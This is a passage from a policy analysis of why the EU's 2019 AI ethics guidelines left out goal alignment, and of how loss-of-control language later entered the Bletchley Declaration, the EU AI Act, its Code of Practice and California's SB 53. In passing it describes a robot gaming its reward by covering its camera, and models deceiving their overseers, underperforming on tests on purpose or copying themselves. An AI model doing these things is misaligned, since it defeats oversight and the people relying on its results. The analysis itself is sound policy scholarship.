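- **Red teaming** means asking experts to attack a system on purpose. This one could have helped, since Avin and Belfield wanted red teams to look for safety problems as well as security flaws, and a team that read the reward rule would soon have thought of the camera.

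Most of the other methods also concern attackers, thieves or careless publication. These methods include confidential reporting of vulnerabilities, training on encrypted data, and possibly monitoring hardware, talent, code and data the way governments monitor nuclear material. Avin and Belfield did not ask the group to add alignment, or to check whether a system's goal is the intended one.

The alignment researchers took most of the methods from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report they had written with researchers from universities and industry. The report covers what criminals, terrorists and rogue states could do with AI within five years. Better goal alignment would not help in such cases, because the harm comes from the user.

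Researchers who knew about alignment chose to write about misuse. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had described the circling boat in 2016, helped write the report on malicious use, as did Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Misuse had the advantage of already being on governments' agendas. Avin and Belfield quote a passage on preventing malicious use from the EU's Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, which had come out eleven days before the draft. They had already discussed their recommendations with several European governments.

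The respondents from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also did not comment on section 5.5, on longer-term concerns, although the group had specifically asked for views on it and CSER was an obvious respondent. They described CSER simply as a centre that studies the security implications of emerging technologies. One of their 15 suggestions was for more balanced public stories about AI, in place of the "robot apocalypse". They may have decided that defending section 5.5 would damage their credibility on everything else, or they may have left that argument to Jaan Tallinn, a CSER co-founder and member of the group.

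### Other comments on the draft

Eleven other published responses also contain no request to add goal alignment. They are a small sample of the more than 500 comments the AI HLEG received, so the rest may well include such a request.

Most respondents in this sample who discussed section 5.5, on long-term concerns, disliked it. In its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the group to exclude these concerns as "closer to science fiction than science", or, if it insisted on keeping them, to add a section on the long-term benefits of AI. Giacomo Tesio reached a similar view from the opposite political direction. In *About European Draft for AI Ethics Guidelines*, published on a website for programmers, he called the section the "usual sci-fi based fears" and was much more worried about a few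 rich people controlling semi-autonomous weapons. CEC European Managers, a managers' association, rejected the idea that machines could become conscious. Only the Conference of European Churches (2019) showed any interest in the long-term questions, because it thought religions had something to contribute on consciousness and moral decisions.

Several respondents came close to the problem of wrong goals when they wrote about ordinary systems:

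| Respondent | Nearest point to goal alignment |
|---|---|
| Center for Data Innovation | Operators should be able to verify that algorithms work as they intend |
| CEC European Managers | Algorithms that maximise utility may reinforce themselves, for example by showing people only results based on earlier decisions |
| Tesio | If engineers build in an ethical signal, who decides its weight, and what if other inputs overwhelm it? |

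Surprisingly, the Center for Data Innovation, the harshest critic of section 5.5, proposed something fairly close to the missing check. Under its principle of "algorithmic accountability", operators could verify that their algorithms do what they intend and correct harmful results. However, the Center offered this principle as a replacement for transparency and explainability, and placed the duty mainly on the operator. If a cleaning robot left an office floor dirty, the office manager would have to find out why, while the engineer who wrote the robot's reward rule could keep it secret.

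Other respondents focused on people's intentions or on attackers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights organisation, suggested asking whether systems are "being used as intended", which is a question about users. It also discussed recommendation algorithms, but as a conflict between diversity and personal choice rather than as systems that might optimise for the wrong measure. CISPA, the German research centre for information security, wanted IT security to be a separate requirement that included protection against tampering with the learning process (*Comments on the “Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI”*, 2019).

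In the Dutch government's *Non paper NL Ministry of Interior and Kingdom relations* (2019), officials approved of a failsafe shutdown and wanted an arbiter to record its use. They objected to the word "trained". They wrote that machines are "configured" to map an input to a predefined output, much as a thermometer does. On that view, a system has no learned goal that could be wrong.

The remaining responses came from churches and humanists. They raised community life, human rights, military uses and democratic control, according to the European Commission's *Comments from members of the Art.17 Dialogue on the Ethics Guidelines*, which summarizes five of them, including the response from the Conference of European Churches.

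### Häggström's contribution

Olle Häggström, the mathematician who worked with Metzinger on the rejected texts, was more closely involved in the drafting than any other outsider known to have worked on existential risk. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a blog post published the day after the Guidelines, Häggström (2019) mentions that he commented on the draft in January and helped Metzinger towards the end of the group's work.

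He does not describe the passages. Metzinger was responsible for the red lines and was the main defender of the long-term section, so the passages could have concerned either. Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment with the Guidelines and agreed with his accusation of ethics washing.

His experience suggests that the members' dispute over AGI was a bigger obstacle than lack of access. He had an ally among the 52 members and could propose wording while the text was still open, but in the final weeks the members were still arguing about whether AGI belonged in the document at all. Text from someone known for his interest in existential risk, brought in by one side of that argument, was unlikely to be accepted whatever it said.

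### Reasons for holding back

Some of the silence was deliberate. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, public outreach was limited in 2017 largely because all the organisations were being cautious, for fear of framing the issues unhelpfully. They had some reason for caution, as newspapers tended to illustrate articles on AI risk with pictures of the Terminator. Both the Center for Data Innovation and Tesio would soon compare section 5.5 with science fiction.

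Others held back because they did not know what to ask for. In a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Carrick Flynn of FHI argued that the field's main bottleneck was a set of poorly defined and entangled research questions. Until researchers had sorted these out, he thought, the field could not make good use of most people who wanted to work on policy. In August 2018, two months after the Expert Group first met, Allan Dafoe of FHI published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, a long list of research questions about very advanced AI, grouped under the technical landscape, the politics of AI and ideal forms of governance. Drafters would have found little in it that they could copy as a requirement for the makers of current products.

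A preference for technical work also played a part. Donors could see what a technical researcher would do, but the path into policy work was harder to specify, and the 2017 article gives this as the likely reason policy funding lagged. Some people in the field also feared premature regulation. A rule based on the alignment methods of 2018 might have forced firms to use a poor test for years and turned AI researchers against the subject.

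These were fairly good reasons to say little about superintelligence, since nobody had a tested policy to offer and a badly worded warning could do damage. They were much weaker reasons to say little about misspecified objectives in ordinary products. Policymakers can ask a firm to compare its reward rule with a separate measure of success without a theory of great-power politics, and the request is unlikely to attract press coverage about killer robots. The fear of premature regulation hardly applied to the Guidelines, which were voluntary and which the group intended to revise. But few people were in a position to notice this, because those who understood reward rules were mostly doing technical research, and the few who worked on policy mostly studied the long term.

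### Where alignment researchers did take part

Alignment researchers worked on some official and professional texts. Bostrom and others answered the White House's questions in 2016. The field was most directly involved in the IEEE committee on AGI and superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2019) lists Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, as a co-chair of this committee. MIRI was then the largest group doing technical alignment research, so the field had about as much influence over the IEEE's text as it could have hoped for. The IEEE's general principles still left out the problem of badly specified objectives.

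Alignment researchers also met the people who would write the frameworks. Krakovna (2017), in *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, describes a meeting in October 2017 where she presented DeepMind's safety research and Francesca Rossi of IBM spoke about trustworthy AI systems and the value alignment problem. Eight months later Rossi was a member of the Expert Group. The speakers discussed whether long-term problems distract from near-term ones and concluded that both deserve work. They expected general insights from research on current systems to apply to more advanced ones better than the details would.

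In the United States, a series of workshops at Hastings brought researchers on value alignment together with researchers on machine ethics, who had been trying for more than a decade to build moral reasoning into machines. According to the final report, which the Carnegie Council hosts, some participants cared mainly about controlling future AGI, while many others worked on the safety of nearer-term systems. These meetings show that the two sides were talking to each other, but workshops produce contacts and papers, and neither of the two meetings had the task of drafting a requirement. The Cambridge researchers built a closer relationship with the Commission from 2020 onwards, after the Guidelines had settled the list of requirements.

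### What more proposals could have achieved

More support for section 5.5 would probably have achieved nothing in Brussels. The group's own draft already had a footnote on losing alignment, and one member fought for it with help from an outside expert, but it was still removed. Twenty more comments in its favour would not have changed the minds of members who thought AGI was unrealistic, and because the group decided by consensus, those members could block the footnote.

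Practical suggestions had more success. Avin and Belfield proposed 15 methods, including red teams and protection for whistleblowers, and the final Guidelines include those two. The managers' association suggested adding sustainability to the ethical principles, and the churches wanted ecological concerns on a par with human wellbeing. The group then added the environment to the name of a requirement. Other people may have made the same suggestions, and members may have wanted these changes anyway, but nobody in the group is known to have opposed them.

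A modest proposal about written goals could have been in the same position. Firms would predictably have objected that disclosure would expose their intellectual property, as the Center for Data Innovation had already argued against transparency. The group kept transparency despite that complaint, so the same objection need not have blocked the proposal.

A separate heading for goal alignment was much less realistic. The group was reducing ten requirements to seven, and it merged robustness with safety even though two specialists had asked it to keep them separate. At best, a few well-written comments from alignment researchers would probably have added a question to the assessment list or a sentence to the advice on testing. Either addition would have been enough to make the office robot's manufacturer look at its reward rule.

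## Loss of control in official texts after 2022

In the autumn of 2023, several official texts returned to the subject that the Expert Group had cut from its draft in 2019. The usual term was loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Loss of control overlaps with goal alignment, because a capable system with a wrong goal may resist correction. But the two are different. For example, the office robot that covers its camera has a wrong goal, but anyone can switch it off.

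These later texts make it possible to test the six explanations, because only some of the conditions that may have kept goal alignment out in 2019 had changed by then.

### What each explanation predicts

All six explanations are compatible with official texts eventually taking up the subject. They differ on when this would happen, in what kind of document, and whether drafters would issue a warning or set a requirement for firms.

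| Explanation | When | Where | Warning or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters had narrow AI in mind | Soon after general-purpose models spread | Rules for those models, not for single-purpose products | Either |
| Drafters copied older templates | No particular date | Texts that do not build on data protection, product safety or medical ethics | Requirements only in a new kind of law |
| Drafters wanted auditable requirements | Requirements once a test exists | Wherever a test exists, including product rules | Warning first, requirement later |
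| Drafters avoided speculative risks | When evidence or expert opinion makes the risk look real | Texts on the most advanced models | Warning first, requirement later |
| Groups had few alignment researchers | When such researchers join a drafting group | Whatever that group drafts | As strong as the group's mandate allows |
| Alignment researchers took little part in policy | A few years after they turn to policy | Texts on which they commented | Either |

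The auditability and speculation explanations both predict that warnings will come first, but their predictions differ for ordinary products. If drafters left out goals because they had no test for them, they would add goals to product rules as soon as a test existed. The simplest test, comparing a system's reward rule with a separate measure of success, was feasible in 2019.

### The NIST list of January 2023

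The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. NIST had issued full drafts in March and August 2022, so most of the text predates the chatbot. The framework's list of the characteristics of a trustworthy system again omits goal alignment. It describes such a system as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias under control.

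The quarrels and consensus rule in Brussels, where each of 52 members could hold up the text, can't explain why the list of properties in the NIST framework has no entry on goals. NIST wrote the framework through public workshops and rounds of comment. A complete lack of outside advice can't explain the omission either, because in June 2022 Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published detailed guidance on catastrophic AI risks that they had written with the framework in mind. The final text does advise stopping development when catastrophic risks are present, possibly because of such proposals.

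NIST took its definition of validity from an international standard, under which a firm needs evidence that a system meets the requirements for its intended use. The cleaning robot would fail on its results, as it would under the Guidelines, because a dirty floor is evidence that it does not meet those requirements.

### Three texts in four days

Official texts had touched on loss of control before late 2023. The White House report of 2016 discussed it, and the British government wrote in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. The voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023 mentioned models that copy themselves. Three more texts with such wording came out between 30 October and 2 November 2023. One was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development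 and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large model that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping people make weapons or by permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Section 4.2 required developers of such models to report their safety tests to the government. Until NIST had written guidance on testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

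The order's reporting requirement was binding but light. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, probably more than any model had used at the time, and a firm that had not tested for self-replication had no results to report. The order also kept an older view of goals. Its definition of AI, which Congress had already written into law, refers to "a given set of human-defined objectives". The order's warning about models that deceive the people in charge appears one page later.

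On the same day, the G7 group of wealthy democracies published its code for developers of advanced AI, which the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes as voluntary. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists seven kinds of risk to consider in testing, including models "making copies of themselves" or training other models, but does not mention alignment. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* calls the clause a tacit endorsement of the view that AI may threaten human existence. This reads a lot into one of seven entries, particularly as the G7 asked firms only to pay attention to each risk "as appropriate".

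Alignment appeared two days later in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed. In the fourth paragraph, on the most capable models, the governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The third paragraph has a list much like those of 2019, including transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight and privacy, but the governments left alignment off it and treated it as a risk from a particular class of model.

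Of the three texts, only the declaration mentioned alignment, whereas the US order required firms to report tests for self-replication. By then the Alignment Research Center, an outside organisation whose testing team later became METR, had a procedure for testing self-replication. In early 2023 it tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and concluded that it could not do so effectively. Nobody had a comparable test for alignment, and in CSER's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* a Cambridge researcher noted that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined". This difference in testing supports the explanation based on auditability.

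The older objection to speculation persisted. The expert reactions collected by the Science Media Centre include the view that deepfakes and biased data were more urgent than the distant risk of AGI. But by November 2023, people who held that view could no longer keep the subject out of a declaration.

### The AI Act before general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act is the best single test because it contains rules for both ordinary products and general-purpose models, and the same institutions negotiated both sets. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models.

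The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* gives reasons that bear on three of the explanations. It states that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the Expert Group's Guidelines. The Commission classified systems by intended purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation". It also limited the list of stand-alone high-risk uses to dangers that had already appeared or that it expected soon, and so deliberately left out distant risks.

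The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) also copied the OECD's phrase about "human-defined objectives" into its definition of AI. Yet the proposal came closer to goal alignment than the Guidelines had. Consider software that ranks job applicants, one of the listed high-risk uses. The maker wants to find good workers, but the only record it has is which past applicants recruiters invited to an interview, so it trains the software to predict invitations. Under the proposal it would have had to:

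- set out its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent" (Article 10)
- test the software against metrics chosen in advance and suited to its purpose (Article 9)
- state in the technical documentation what the system "is designed to optimise for" (Annex IV)

An inspector with this file could see that the software predicts invitations and that the maker treats invitations as a sign of a good worker. The Expert Group's documentation rules had covered the data but not the objective. So a year and a half before ChatGPT, drafters who had narrow systems in mind did require disclosure of the written goal. As the explanation based on auditability predicts, an examiner can check this duty from documents.

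But no article told the maker or anyone else to compare the objective with the purpose. A maker could choose accuracy at predicting invitations as the metric and pass. For hiring software, the maker also carries out the conformity assessment itself.

Member states then softened the rules on human oversight in a compromise draft, so that they would not be "too excessive", and clarified a clause on feedback loops (Council of the EU, 2022). The clause requires makers of systems that keep learning after sale to prevent biased outputs from contaminating later inputs. This resembles Amodei and colleagues' example of the adverts in larger type. But the clause covers only bias, so it would not apply to a system that learned a wrong goal in some other way.

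### How general-purpose models entered the Act

Before ChatGPT came out, governments had added a clause on general-purpose systems to the Council's text, mainly to extend duties designed for high-risk products to them. The law firm White & Case traces the regulation of foundation models to the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023. That position would have required developers of these models to achieve appropriate levels of several properties, including "corrigibility", a term from alignment research for the openness to correction and shutdown that IEEE's committee on AGI had recommended in 2016. The final law does not include corrigibility.

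The reason may be commercial, and it seems to have little to do with the six explanations. According to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*, Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed Parliament's approach on 10 November 2023, and the Council preferred self-regulation through codes of conduct. All three governments had endorsed the Bletchley warning about control eight days earlier. But France and Germany had young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that strict rules might have burdened, so their governments could have believed in the risk and still not wanted to bind these firms.

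Foundation models were one of the last three topics on the negotiators' list of twelve, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2023). The compromise of December 2023 created a new category, systemic risk, for the most capable models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* finds that the compromise drew on Parliament's substance, the Council's structure and the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission (2023) explained in a statement on the agreement that large general-purpose models had become prominent during the negotiations and that some consumer applications had been "non-existent in 2019". This statement, from the institution that had proposed the law, directly supports the narrow AI explanation.

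The words about control are in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act's preamble. Legislators wrote there that "international approaches have so far identified" several risks, and repeated the Bletchley phrase about control and alignment word for word. The passage on weapons and self-replication comes almost verbatim from the G7 code, including the phrase "design acquisition", which presumably lacks a comma. The legislators took the description of the control risk from other governments' texts and did not say how likely they thought it was.

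A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. Article 55 creates the duty. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The word "alignment" also appears in Annex XI as the name of a technique. Providers must describe how they adapted a model, including through alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable.

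### Two kinds of duty in one law

The Act that the European Parliament and Council (2024) adopted treats goals differently depending on what is for sale:

| | High-risk products | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The intended purpose | The model's capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Main sources | The 2019 Guidelines and product safety law | The negotiations of 2023, summit texts, the Digital Services Act |
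| Written goal | State what the system is designed to optimise for | State what the model is designed to optimise for |
| Human control | Let a person monitor and stop the system | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; recital 110 names control |
| Alignment | Not named | Named in recital 110 and an annex on documentation |
| In force from | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |

The adopted definition of AI no longer refers to human-defined objectives but to "explicit or implicit objectives", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*. SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the definition follows the OECD's approach. In recital 12, legislators added that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. They had therefore recognised the problem of the hiring software in the law itself, but they added no duty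 to look for it to the product requirements.

In the EU AI Act's *Recital 27*, legislators recalled the seven headings of 2019, still as non-binding principles and still without goal alignment.

The same negotiators settled both sets of rules in the same months, so the difference between the rules must come from a difference between products and models, not from the date, the negotiators or what researchers could measure by then. The product rules had a ready template and covered mostly narrow systems, while the model rules had no template of their own and covered general ones. This fits both the narrow AI explanation and the template explanation, and the Act alone can't distinguish between them.

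Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties for high-risk products start in December 2027 and August 2028, as the EU AI Act's *Article 15* now records. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. As of December 2026, providers of the most capable models must therefore deal with loss of control, while the binding rules that grew out of the 2019 requirements on robustness and oversight are not yet in force.

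### From a phrase in a recital to a procedure

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, lists loss of control in Appendix 1.4 as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The first possible cause it lists is misalignment with human intent or values.

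Under the code, a signatory develops scenarios in which people lose control of its model, tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the process. Testers should have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The drafters gave 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. Outside evaluators take part unless an exception applies.

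Appendix 1.3.2 includes goal alignment in a list of "model propensities", or tendencies, that could be sources of systemic risk. "Misalignment with human intent" is the first entry, discriminatory bias is the fifth, and resistance to "goal modification" is part of the eighth. This is the closest any official text has come to adding goal alignment to a list of properties. But a propensity matters here only if it could lead to a systemic risk. A language model that has learned to give long-winded answers is misaligned with human intent, but a provider could note this and take no further action.

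Like the European Parliament in its 2017 robotics resolution, the drafters cited the precautionary principle, in their case for risks that the available science can't yet fully assess. They also asked signatories to take account of trends in model development.

The authorship also changed. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning and had become a prominent voice on the risks of advanced AI, chaired one of the three working groups behind the chapter. One vice-chair, Markus Anderljung, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI in Oxford. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including AI safety experts. The list of propensities uses terms from alignment research, such as "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking", so the group's membership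 probably shaped the wording. Membership is a weaker explanation for why the chapter covers loss of control at all, because the Act already mentioned control before the Commission appointed the chairs.

Another chair was Marietje Schaake, who as a member of the European Parliament had co-signed the 2016 amendment to delete the passage on AI surpassing human control. In 2025 her name was on a text that obliges signatories to assess that risk. She may not have changed her mind, since the amendment came without a stated reason and the chairs were drafting under an existing law. Her case suggests that circumstances had changed at least as much as the people involved.

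The code is voluntary, but firms that don't sign it face closer scrutiny and must show compliance with the Act by other means, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Most leading developers signed, and Meta refused. Article 55 is binding whether or not a firm signs. Less than two years after the Bletchley warning, developers faced something close to a requirement on loss of control.

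### California, the scientific reports and the summits

California went furthest in the United States. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk partly by outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, and partly by causes, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing such risks. They must also report critical incidents to the state, including loss of control that injures someone and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The law requires developers to explain how they manage the risk from a misaligned model, but not to show that their models are aligned.

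Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) see loss of control as a growing concern in the EU and the US, citing the EU code, the California law and a bill by US senators Hawley and Blumenthal. But Apollo Research, where they work, warns that policymakers still lack a shared understanding of the term. The EU code defines it as people losing the ability to direct a model, while the California law defines it as a model evading the control of its developer or user. A developer could therefore satisfy one regulator with tests that the other considers irrelevant.

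Scientists were more cautious than legislators about loss of control. The first full *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Bengio chaired with experts nominated by 30 countries, classes it as a malfunction, alongside unreliability and bias. The contributors broadly agreed that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause it, but disagreed widely about the years ahead. The report also discusses goals that developers specify wrongly, as with the covered camera, and goals that systems generalise wrongly from training, as with the carpet-cleaning robot. The second report, of February 2026, still classes loss of control as a malfunction.

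The declarations from the international summits moved away from loss of control. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers warned about models with the capability or tendency to evade human oversight, including by copying themselves without permission. The Paris joint statement of February 2025 did not repeat that warning and concentrated on access, sustainability and trust. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 also concentrated on access, along with development. The OECD updated its principles in May 2024 to add that people should be able to override, repair or decommission systems that behave in undesired ways, but it kept the same five headings. China's AI safety standards committee warned in its September 2024 framework that AI might one day replicate itself and seek power over humans.

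US federal policy also retreated. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its replacement, signed in June 2026, sets up voluntary government access to advanced models. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the government will decide which models to cover by testing their cyber capabilities. Brianna Rosen of the research institute IAPS called that focus understandable, but wanted officials to consider other dangerous capabilities too. The 2026 order has less about control than the one signed in October 2023, even though models had become far more capable and researchers had better tests for deception and hidden goals. This suggests that neither capability nor measurement decides what governments write.

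### Scoring the explanations

| Explanation | Timing | Place | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Mostly good: scattered warnings before ChatGPT, many more soon after | Good: control language attached to advanced models | No clear prediction |
| Older templates | No prediction | Mixed: product rules changed little, but the G7 added self-replication to a text built on the OECD Principles | Good: the strongest duties are in new kinds of law |
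| Auditable requirements | Mixed: self-replication tests came before the duty to report them, but firms must assess misalignment without an agreed test | Poor: products still have no check of objective against purpose | Good: warnings in 2023, duties in 2025 |
| Speculative risk | Good: the texts followed visible progress and expert warnings | Good: frontier models came first | Good in Europe and California, poor in federal US policy |
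| Make-up of groups | Mixed: officials took up control before alignment researchers led any drafting | Mixed: good for the EU code, poor for recital 110 | Mixed: the Act set the code's force |
| Little participation | Weak: engagement grew from 2020, most official wording came from 2023 | Mixed: good for the EU code, poor for the NIST list | No clear prediction |

The explanations based on narrow AI and speculation fit best, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks in the table because so much changed between late 2022 and late 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company leaders, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That year, testers also published early results on self-replication, and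 the British government recruited safety researchers to prepare the Bletchley summit and staff a new institute for testing models. A drafter in October 2023 therefore had better evidence, more capable models, more expert advice and better tests than a drafter in 2019. Five of the explanations predict more about control in the texts of that autumn.

The four documents are also not independent, so they don't count as four separate confirmations. Recital 110 copies the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 text, and the EU code elaborates on the recital.

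The explanations for the omission mostly predict the same thing, and only a few cases help distinguish them. In July 2024 NIST published a generative AI companion to its January 2023 framework, as Executive Order 14110 had instructed. The companion lists 12 risks, from help with weapons to invented facts, but not loss of control. If the framework had left out loss of control because it focused on narrow systems, the companion should have included it, since it covers general-purpose models. NIST explained that it had considered only risks with an existing evidence base and had set aside speculative risks from future systems. Drafters rarely state their reasons, and this one favours the explanation that loss of control was left out as speculative over the explanation that drafters were focused on narrow AI. The same reason may not apply to the Expert Group, which in 2018 had included some concerns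 with very little evidence behind them.

The Digital Services Act of October 2022 also separates the explanations, because it shows that legislators thought the written goals of narrow systems were worth regulating. Article 27 requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendation systems, including the most significant criteria that decide what people see. The largest platforms must also assess how the design of these systems contributes to risks such as harm to public debate. If one of them ranks videos by predicted engagement, it must therefore disclose something close to its written goal and assess whether that goal does harm. Legislators wrote these duties before ChatGPT, without the word "alignment", in response to harms they could already see.

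## Whether the omission was defensible

A fair judgement of the Expert Group depends on what its members could know in April 2019. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators even in 2023, so one can hardly blame the group for not foreseeing it four years earlier. But the circling boat and many similar cases were already public, and the group's draft explained how an advanced system might lose its alignment.

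The group's three omissions should be judged separately. The group did not make alignment a requirement, it did not ask firms to look for misspecified objectives, and it cut the section on longer-term concerns to a paragraph and a footnote. Members fought over the cut, so it was certainly deliberate. There is no record that anyone proposed the other two measures, so for those one can only ask whether a well-informed member could have defended leaving them out.

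### Limited attention

In 2016 Baum reported that Kate Crawford of Microsoft had called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". People who write and read guidelines have limited patience. Nobody had observed an AGI that rewrites itself, but researchers had measured how much worse commercial software performed on the faces of darker-skinned women.

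The Center for Data Innovation added that the group would lose credibility if it did not separate speculative concerns from proven ones. That demand is reasonable, but section 5.5 of the draft already met it by calling its long-term concerns speculative by nature. The Center was actually objecting to the group's claims that AI could interfere with democracy, and the group kept democracy in the final text.

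Limited attention is a good reason not to give AGI several pages in a document for hospitals and insurers, but a poor reason to leave out misspecified objectives, which were already a problem in recommendation systems with millions of users. Adding a question about them to the assessment list would have taken two lines.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

The argument from limited attention treats present and distant concerns as competitors, and several researchers had begun to dispute this before the Guidelines came out. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described a quarrel between "presentists" and "futurists" and thought it mattered less than the division between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who develop it for the good of society. Presentists and futurists who want AI to benefit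 society can work together, although he expected that they would often do better to talk about near-term AI, because more people care about it.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see these concerns as disconnected. They argued that policies and collaborations set up for today's problems can affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on today's problems can use the forecasts of those who look further ahead. Their comment came out in January 2019, while the Expert Group was collecting responses to its draft.

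Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) explains more precisely what went wrong in section 5.5, though the Expert Group could not have read it. The paper found that people use "long-term" for four different things: how advanced a system is, how far off its effects are, how uncertain they are and how extreme they are. Confusing these leads researchers to neglect the long-term effects of current systems. The Expert Group confused them by limiting its long-term concerns to machines that did not exist. This excluded the recommendation algorithm that promotes extremist content, a current system with a known objective whose effects on a country's politics could last for decades.

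In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested a way to work around such disagreements, which Stix knew first-hand from coordinating the Expert Group in its later phase. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where judges may agree that a search was illegal without agreeing on why privacy matters. People with near-term and long-term concerns could likewise support the same AI policies for different reasons.

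A question about whether a system's objective matches its purpose would have suited this approach well. Virginia Dignum could have supported it because she holds designers responsible for what they build, and Thomas Metzinger because it might help people control more capable systems later. Neither would have had to concede anything about AGI. People who agree on a rule without settling why it exists may disagree about how it applies to a new case, but that seems a minor drawback for a question in a voluntary checklist.

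Most of this literature comes from people who already took long-term risk seriously and had an interest in persuading others that the two agendas fit together. But the case for a check on written goals does not depend on their being right about long-term risk.

### Requirements that firms cannot meet

A firm that can't meet one requirement may stop taking the others seriously. The Center for Data Innovation thought the draft already contained requirements that firms couldn't meet. It pointed out that an organisation that never harmed anyone could never use AI to replace a worker, even if workers as a whole ended up better off. It also doubted that data practices could match people's preferences, because preferences differ from person to person.

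The group evidently did not accept the argument in this strict form, since it kept explainability, which the Center wanted to drop. But a defender of the omission could reply that a list can include only so many aspirations, so a group that already had several had good reason not to add another.

For alignment as a heading, this reply is convincing. No firm in 2019 could have demonstrated what its system had learned to pursue, and a heading called "alignment" would probably have led companies to declare that their products were aligned with their values, which would have told an auditor nothing. The *Asilomar AI Principles* had included value alignment two years earlier, so including it was also a reasonable choice, but those were principles for a research community and came with no checklist. **Leaving alignment off the list of requirements was therefore defensible.**

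The argument does nothing for misspecified objectives, because firms could easily have compared their reward rules with a separate measure of success.

### What safety and oversight already covered

Defenders of the omission can also point to provisions that deal with goals indirectly. In the draft, the AI HLEG included "minimizing unintended consequences and errors" under safety. It advised firms to have internal and external ethics experts accompany a system's design and deployment, because AI might have unknown consequences. It also wanted scrutiny to depend on the stakes, and noted that a system recommending songs is less sensitive than one recommending a critical medical treatment. A firm that took these provisions seriously might well have examined its reward rules without being told to.

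The Center for Data Innovation also thought one should ask of any reported harm whether the next version of the product fixed it, and whether the product lost out to competitors without the problem. This helps the defence, because customers of the office robot that covers its camera would complain about the dirt, and the maker would have to fix the robot or lose their business.

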